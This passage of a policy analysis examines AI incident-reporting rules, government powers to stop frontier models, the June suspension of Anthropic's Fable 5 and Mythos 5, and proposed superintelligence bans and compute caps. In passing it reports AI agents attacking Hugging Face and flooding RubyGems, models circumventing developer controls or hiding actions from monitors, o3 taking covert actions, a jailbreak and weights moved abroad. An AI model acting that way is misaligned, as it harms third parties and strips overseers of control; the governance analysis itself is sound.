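The Commission has drafted detailed guidance on serious incidents, but according to the law firm Freshfields it covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. LawAI wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines for models to confirm that serious incidents include attacks by a model and near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests rewarding companies that report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI would go further and consider a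 safe harbor like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. A safe harbor should cover the act of reporting and honest mistakes but not reckless conduct that the report reveals, because otherwise a company could avoid a penalty for recklessness by reporting it.

### Rewriting California's definition

California may fix its own law first. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to SB 53, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI has proposed making certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can usually observe these events without deciding whether its model was deceptive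 or how much the risk of catastrophe has increased.

LawAI would apply the reporting duty to every foundation model a frontier developer builds, including those still in training, so no one would have to determine how much compute the internal model used. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a deadline that starts on discovery would otherwise give them a reason not to look. The state's emergency services office could add new kinds of incident by regulation.

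Developers would also report near misses and other events that they considered important to public safety, public health or national security. This catch-all would be hard to enforce if a company claimed it had thought an event trivial, though internal messages might disprove the claim. It is still worth having because no list written today will include every failure of next year's models.

"Circumvention" needs a narrower definition, because an agent that uses a forbidden command to save a file has circumvented a control, and large companies may see this constantly. California could require a report within 72 hours when a model's actions reach an outside system, when someone gains unauthorized access to unreleased weights, or when an escape defeats a major safeguard. Developers could report smaller, contained failures as quarterly totals with a few examples. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic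 reporting for many events. When a rapid report would interfere with containing the damage, they favor a simple notice first and details later. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems incident in May, and the state would have had two months to ask about the company's testing before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

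## When can a government order a model stopped?

A government can stop a dangerous model only if the developer is technically able to shut it down and the law lets somebody order the shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but left the decision to them unless the attorney general went to court. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders would create a power to stop models without requiring developers to prepare for such an order.

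### Being able to shut a model down

SB 1047's final text would have required a developer, before it began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting the model's training and the operation of every original or modified version that the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. The developer would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol and take account of any disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure.

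The AI Kill Switch Act divides the task into smaller capabilities. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 13, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop inference, so that the system no longer processes requests
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

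The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The company would carry out any order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the department would have no direct access to its servers.

The list omits training, which SB 1047 included. A company that could disconnect every customer within a minute but could not quickly halt a training run would probably comply.

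Shutting down a chatbot is fairly simple because every answer comes from the company's servers. Agents are harder to shut down because stopping inference prevents an agent from choosing its next action but doesn't stop a program it has already installed on someone else's computer. Similarly, switching off the agents that flooded RubyGems with packages would not have removed those packages. A company therefore needs records of where its agents have acted, but the bill requires it to preserve them only after it receives an order.

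The bill does not mention drills either, although a shutdown procedure that nobody has practiced may fail. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so the standards could be published three months after the binding rules.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, said that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a federal standard would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that companies would do only the minimum instead of competing to be safer. Any minimum standard could have that effect, but this one would displace little competition because customers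 have almost no way to compare how well companies can switch off their models.

### Homeland Security's power to act after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the secretary of homeland security issue an order once a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Some covered incidents harm nobody, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But a danger that had appeared only in tests would not be a covered incident, so the secretary could not order anything if, for example, a company's testers found that a model already on sale could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

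An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection.

Suppose the secretary issues an order at noon on March 1, 2027. The company has until noon on March 3 to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company petitions on March 3, the secretary has until March 8 to respond, and the petition counts as refused if no response comes. The company also has until April 30 to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. Treating silence as refusal gives the company an answer by a fixed date, but the company could arrive in court without having received any reasons to challenge.

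These orders have no expiry date, and the bill does not require the secretary to lift one after the danger has passed. Because the definition of an incident is so broad, proportionality is the main safeguard against an indefinite shutdown over a minor fault. A 30-day limit, renewable with written reasons, would be a better one.

Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, but Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair in November, which will give him more influence over the agenda in January.

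### Commerce's power to act on an "imminent" risk

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, draft of July 22) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. An order could cover all of a developer's work on the model or only certain users, purposes or channels of access. It could also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.

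The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is years away. A foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a pandemic in three years would qualify, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. A court would probably resist this reading, since Congress presumably used the word to narrow the power.

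The ordinary meaning of "imminent", that harm is about to happen, may be too narrow. Suppose tests show that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, and its developer plans to publish the weights in ten days. An attack might take eight months to prepare, so the harm would not be imminent in the ordinary sense, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The bill should treat a risk as imminent if waiting would probably remove the last chance to prevent the harm.

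*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the bill would give officials a lot of information but let them act only on large events. A developer that lost control of a model for an hour without anyone being hurt would have to report it within 72 hours, but the secretary could restrict the model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could add a smaller power, such as requiring a specific safeguard after a serious incident.

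The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. A provisional order would last no more than 45 days. A final order would require a written finding that set out the facts, and it would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding, so the order could not become a permanent prohibition by default. The secretary would have to lift any order once the developer met its stated conditions or the risk was no longer imminent.

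If the secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2027, the developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. If the developer made the request on the last day, a decision would be due by April 10. The secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it, but could choose who conducted the hearing.

The provisional order would lapse on April 15. If the secretary had still not ruled on the developer's application by then, there could be no final order, and the secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. Government delay would therefore allow the model to run again, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the model would stay switched off during a delay.

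Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. The secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days without any court examining the evidence, by never issuing a final order. Developers could challenge final orders in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would remain in force unless the court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Congress should let the court review any provisional order that lasts longer than a week or two.

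### A judge's order and a European request

Anthropic's draft bill, which its representatives showed to congressional offices in the autumn, would leave the decision to a federal judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the Commerce Department would ask the district court in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both include.

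Involving a judge would protect companies from a secretary with a grudge, but the judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence quickly. Speed need not be a serious problem, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and Congress could make sure this procedure was available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

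The European Union already has this power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission need not wait for an incident or show that harm is imminent.

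The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request. Before making one, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make those binding instead. A developer could presumably challenge a request in the EU's courts, but filing a case does not by itself suspend the request.

Article 93 is less clear about models that are not for sale. Restricting or withdrawing a model affects its availability on the European market, but may not stop the developer from using it internally or continuing to train it. The act defines "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what recalling published weights would involve.

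| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | Duration and review | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident | Secretary of homeland security | Systems offered to outsiders | No expiry; petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Yes, but only after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Development, deployment and internal use | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90; hearing, then district court | Yes |
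| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | A judge rules before the suspension | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Availability on the European market | No fixed limit; EU courts | Yes |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

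In June 2026, the US government used a law written to control exports to force a company to withdraw frontier models from the public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that this was the first time it had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

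The Commerce Department normally uses such letters to control physical goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can privately tell a company that an activity now requires a license. Just Security notes that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

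The letter probably could not lawfully restrict ordinary use of the models. The Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what the military-intelligence uses were. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

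Fable 5's customers receive its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein explains that export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot. A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would mainly have excluded Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

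The letter did not explain the government's security concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

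Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company understood that someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

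The public evidence does not show which account is right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if the capability itself was the problem. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. An independent technical assessment would have been more useful than either side's statement.

About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls around the end of June, and Anthropic restored the models after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

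Sacks presented the controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. Anthropic maintained that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its October draft would provide such a process by requiring a judge's approval and barring other agencies from suspending a model.

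The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorized the June order. A person getting around a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident, and the bill's revenue test would probably have excluded models this new. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have needed to show an imminent risk of catastrophe. The main dispute would probably have been whether the model gave help that was "not publicly available", given Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5. To make a provisional order final, the government would also have had to state its factual basis in writing. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have heard the government's evidence before any customer lost access.

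### Copies, foreign servers and dependent services

A stop order works best while a model runs only on computers the developer controls. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters is a 400-gigabyte file.

400 × 8 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 3,200 seconds

Anyone with a fast office connection could download the weights in about 53 minutes. An order issued the next morning could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded.

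The FRONTIER Act would automatically extend an order to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned versions and merges with other models. Otherwise a company could alter the weights slightly and release the result under a new name. An order would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the stopped model's outputs or weights. This may be too broad, because it could cover a harmless spam filter trained on the stopped model's text unless the secretary exempted it.

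The range of people an order binds is much narrower than the range of models it can cover. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order could probably keep using them. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover slightly more parties, because it could apply to a cloud company that earned at least $500 million a year from hosting a published model, though not to smaller hosts or private users.

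An American developer would have to obey a US order covering its servers in Ireland, but a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore one. Officials would be unlikely to reach a copy that thieves, or the model itself, had moved to an unknown server abroad. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that officials can track by serial number. That argument is persuasive for weights in circulation, but in June Anthropic's own servers were an effective chokepoint, so one letter could disable the models worldwide within hours.

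Stopping a model can also hurt people who depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, an immediate shutdown could cause the kind of harm the order was meant to prevent. According to Gizmodo, critics of the June controls objected in a letter that American cybersecurity professionals had lost tools they used for defense. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models as a fallback, similar to the earlier versions mentioned in the AI Kill Switch Act.

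That bill would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow partial orders and require a timeline for compliance, but it would not require the secretary to weigh the harm a suspension might cause. Congress should add that requirement, and require developers to identify, before an emergency, the critical services that rely on their models.

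Thierer doubts that the government could order a model stopped fast enough to prevent a cyberattack. The June suspension shows that a cooperative company can act within hours, but the government has to know which company to call. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility for the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face announced it. An emergency power is more likely to help with a danger that lasts for days, or one that testers find before release, than with an attack that is over before officials hear about it.

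### Preventing misuse of the power

Thierer also thinks a federal kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The June case partly supports that fear. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the ban had been right. This does not prove retaliation, because officials may have had evidence they could not publish. A well-drafted law would let somebody outside the executive branch check whether they did.

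Anthropic's requirement of a judge is the most direct protection. The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. It would require the secretary to send Congress a copy of every order within three days and to report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The secretary would also have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but not provisional ones, so the public might never learn the official grounds for a 45-day suspension.

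Before making a formal finding, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the secretary had already published. A secretary who published no methods would have no such duty. The sponsors should set a deadline for publishing the methods, because an assessment based on methods chosen in advance is much harder to tailor to an unpopular company.

Congress could also combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model immediately for seven days and requiring a judge to approve any extension. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, and the company would get a hearing before an independent judge within a week.

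Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, confirms that they intended this. The clause might not have prevented the June letter, because the government could have given foreign military use or national security in general as its reason. CNA's account of Anthropic's draft suggests a broader bar on suspensions by other agencies. A better clause would apply to any order that in practice took a frontier model away from the general public, whatever reason the government gave.

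The exclusivity clause could also conflict with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. The clause would prevent any other law from authorizing a restriction on this ground unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Department had the authority to issue it. The sponsors should settle which department is in charge before either bill passes, because a developer could use the dispute to keep a dangerous model running.

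## How have bans and pauses on superintelligence been drafted?

A ban on superintelligence, unlike an emergency order against an existing model, has to describe systems that do not exist yet, in terms that developers and officials can apply in advance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines these systems mainly by what they can do. Other drafts restrict the computing power or the buildings that developers would need.

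### The permanent ban

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, a comparison that would be hard to make in court. It would also ban AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute either kind of system, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

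A ban limited to finished superintelligence might come too late, because a system able to disempower humanity could probably also prevent people from deleting it. Bernie Sanders' bill would therefore also ban systems that show certain warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include the ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

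At least one existing model arguably displays one of these traits, deceiving people. OpenAI's o3 still occasionally took covert actions after researchers had trained it not to, and even deception this rare may count as displaying the trait.

The first trait on the list is the ability to automate AI research and development or to "greatly accelerate" it. Casar described a narrower aim in the sponsors' September announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. He wanted to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The listed trait may well also cover a coding assistant that doubles an engineer's research output without replacing her.

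The same announcement states that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine *Reason* concludes that the bill would outlaw models frontier companies already have. This follows from the bill's wording, and the sponsors may partly intend it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development.

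The clause bans a capability regardless of how people use it. A model that can write training code can also write payroll software, but a company could not keep the model even if it used it only for payroll. The sponsors want the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but AI research consists largely of programming, so a developer would struggle to remove a model's ability to do that research without also removing its ability to write other software. A rule about the activity, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a model helps to build its successor, would still let the company use the model for payroll software.

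Casar may be moving toward such a rule. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress and said he thought it might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A skinny bill would need its own definition. The bill could, for example, prohibit developers from letting a model choose training experiments, run them and act on the results unless a person approved each experiment. Inspectors would need the company's logs to check this, and engineers in a hurry might approve every experiment.

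### Prison, dissolution and destruction

People who recklessly violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected to a violation.

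The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone building a bomb, a developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Anyone who starts a large training run today knows that the model may be able to deceive people, so a prosecutor could argue that starting the run was reckless. A company that had already trained a model would have a strong reason not to test it for the six traits. Congress could reduce both problems by protecting developers who promptly report a prohibited trait and disable the model.

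The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its weights, and inspectors who watch a company wipe its servers cannot prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

### The pause and what would end it

The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold as in the EU AI Act. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, trained with 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, would be at more than ten times this threshold.

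The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter, which is government permission to run a particular kind of business, such as a national bank. The company would submit plans for each model before development and obtain approval before deployment.

"Fully staffed" is a poor test for when the pause should end, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing lenient rules. Even a willing government might need years to fill the posts. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

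The test also does not depend on whether anyone has learned to make advanced AI safe. A public statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed prohibiting superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. That condition is much closer to the reason for the ban, but an official would have trouble certifying a consensus. Congress could instead list the tests and rules that the department must have in force, and let a court decide whether they all are.

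The compute figure would matter most at the start, because investigators can check it from a company's records. Finding the precursor traits takes specialized testing, and the department meant to do it would not yet exist.

The bill's sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Those promises were conditional on danger, but the bill would stop work above 10²⁵ operations even if a company's safeguards were adequate.

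### Stopping the data centers

Sanders had introduced a different kind of bill six months earlier, on March 25. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also count, whatever its use, if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either had liquid cooling or could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. A national laboratory's supercomputer for simulating the climate could meet the second test without running any AI.

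A site drawing 20 megawatts can train a powerful model. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site can run about 14,300 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, together they would take about 20 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer could therefore build just below the power limit, train a model large enough for the Sanders and Casar pause, and argue that it had not done so "at scale".

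Existing data centers could keep running, so the bill would not stop anyone from training superintelligence in them. The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". If the term covers replacing old chips with faster ones, the country's AI computing power would stay roughly constant; otherwise, companies could multiply that power without constructing new buildings.

Data centers are much easier to find than AI capabilities because they need planning permission and grid connections, and satellites can photograph them. The energy secretary could also issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no fines or prison terms.

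Under its terms, the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and required federal approval of AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth, protect the climate, guard against higher electricity bills, give communities a veto over new sites, and ensure union jobs. Most of these conditions have little to do with superintelligence, so even if Congress solved the safety problem, it would still have to settle matters such as labor policy. It could instead simply repeal the moratorium, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

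### Capping compute

A cap on compute applies to existing data centers as well as new ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, proposes two caps. As set out in the book's *Appendixes*, they would bar any developer from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one.

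The US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ operations. Chipmakers would have to build controls into their hardware and software so that a closely connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 2,500 of the chips in the example above, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. Such a cluster would take almost 32 years to reach the training cap, so the controls would cover many universities and businesses that could never break the rule alone. The low threshold makes it harder to split a forbidden training run among many sites.

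An international agency would later take over setting the caps. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers showed that larger models were safe, perhaps with something close to mathematical proof.

Aguirre counts compute more thoroughly than any American law. A model's total includes every computation that could have changed its output, so a distilled model's total includes the compute of the larger model it was distilled from. This closes the gap New York left when it dropped its distillation clause. The same rule applies to groups of agents, so if one agent's answer depends on messages from a thousand others, their compute counts too.

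The method would be hard to apply to training data from the internet because AI now writes much of it. Unless a person had significantly changed a passage, a developer would have to add the compute of the model that produced it, and usually nobody knows which model that was. The cap on running models is also ambiguous. Aguirre's approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster, so a chatbot that served 100 million people from 250,000 chips would reach the cap, even though each conversation used a tiny share of the cluster's capacity. The rule should apply separately to systems whose outputs do not affect one another.

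When Aguirre published the caps in 2025, they left some room above existing models. If frontier models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, as a complaint in Hot Air claimed, the training cap would stop the next generation and might catch some current models. His plan is unclear about how it would treat those current models. Its first step would halt only new training runs, but his table of risk tiers would also prohibit deploying any model above either cap.

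### A treaty with lower limits

Lawyers and researchers have also drafted agreements between countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

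MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about three times the limit. Like American legislators, the drafters chose compute because it is easier to determine in advance than a model's abilities.

They accept that people will keep using models whose weights are already public. But the agreement would prevent large improvements to older models by banning further training that uses more than 10²³ operations.

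According to the draft, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5,400.

16 chips × 168 hours × $2 = $5,376

At the same rate, reaching the limit on further training would cost about $54,000, and reaching the threshold for the outright ban would cost about $540,000. The same 16 chips could reach the ban threshold in about two years. A university group or a small company could therefore break the agreement, and inspectors would have to look for equipment that fits in an office server room.

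Compute limits become less effective as researchers find ways to build equally capable models with less compute. Aguirre would lower the cap in response. MIRI's Article VIII would instead restrict research on better algorithms, which would keep the limits useful for longer but is the most intrusive idea in any of these drafts. Satellites would not detect a graduate student discovering a more efficient training method with a whiteboard and a few chips. The restriction would also affect work on cheaper, ordinary AI, since the same method might make both a translation tool and a frontier model more efficient.

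| Draft | What it prohibits | Who decides | How officials could detect a violation | What else it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill, permanent ban | Capabilities, including six precursor traits | New department, then the courts | Testing models; whistleblowers | Current coding assistants and chatbots |
| Sanders and Casar bill, pause | Developing systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | New department, once it exists | Chip and electricity records | Large models with no dangerous ability |
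| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Energy secretary verifies; Congress ends it | Permits, satellite images, inspections | Scientific supercomputers |
| Aguirre's caps | Training above 10²⁷ operations, or running a model above 10²⁰ a second | US regulator, then an international agency | Registration and reports from the chips | Popular chatbots that use many chips |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations; some research | Participating governments and a technical body | Monitoring from 10²² operations | University projects and efficiency research |

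### The cost of stopping

All of these drafts would delay some benefits. Casar answers that his bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken of the "medical breakthroughs" the technology could bring. A specialized model that predicts how proteins fold could probably continue under the pause, but scientists also use large general-purpose models, which the bill would hold back. Aguirre's caps would prevent less research than the pause because they allow models a hundred times larger, while MIRI's limit would prevent the most.

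Sanders has compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. If that is realistic, a delay of a year or two may be justified, but a pause that lasts until a department has filled every vacancy is harder to justify. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry disagree with him, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The Los Angeles Times reported that Scholz endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

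### If other countries carry on

Some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the critics' concern about developers in other countries.

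The bill would address foreign developers by requiring the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, and by making it US policy to use export controls for the same purpose. But the pause would start immediately, while negotiations might take years. President Trump is also unlikely to negotiate a ban. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI generally.

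S. 4214 would use chip exports to put pressure on other countries. From the day it became law, the commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale training to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Those include the provisions on union jobs and electricity bills. Hardly any ally would qualify, and the United States would not have such laws itself. The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips and give them a reason to buy Chinese ones. Allies could more easily meet a condition limited to AI safety.

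Aguirre would let Washington lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. This would keep the United States from pausing alone, but it would also let one large country end the pause by refusing. The findings in S. 4214 quote industry leaders who set similar conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on the same terms.

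A treaty avoids the problem of which country goes first, if all the countries with advanced chips join and can check on one another. MIRI's drafters mention the 1963 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. An AI treaty could similarly begin with large data centers and add small clusters once inspectors could reliably find them.

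### Who controls the controllers

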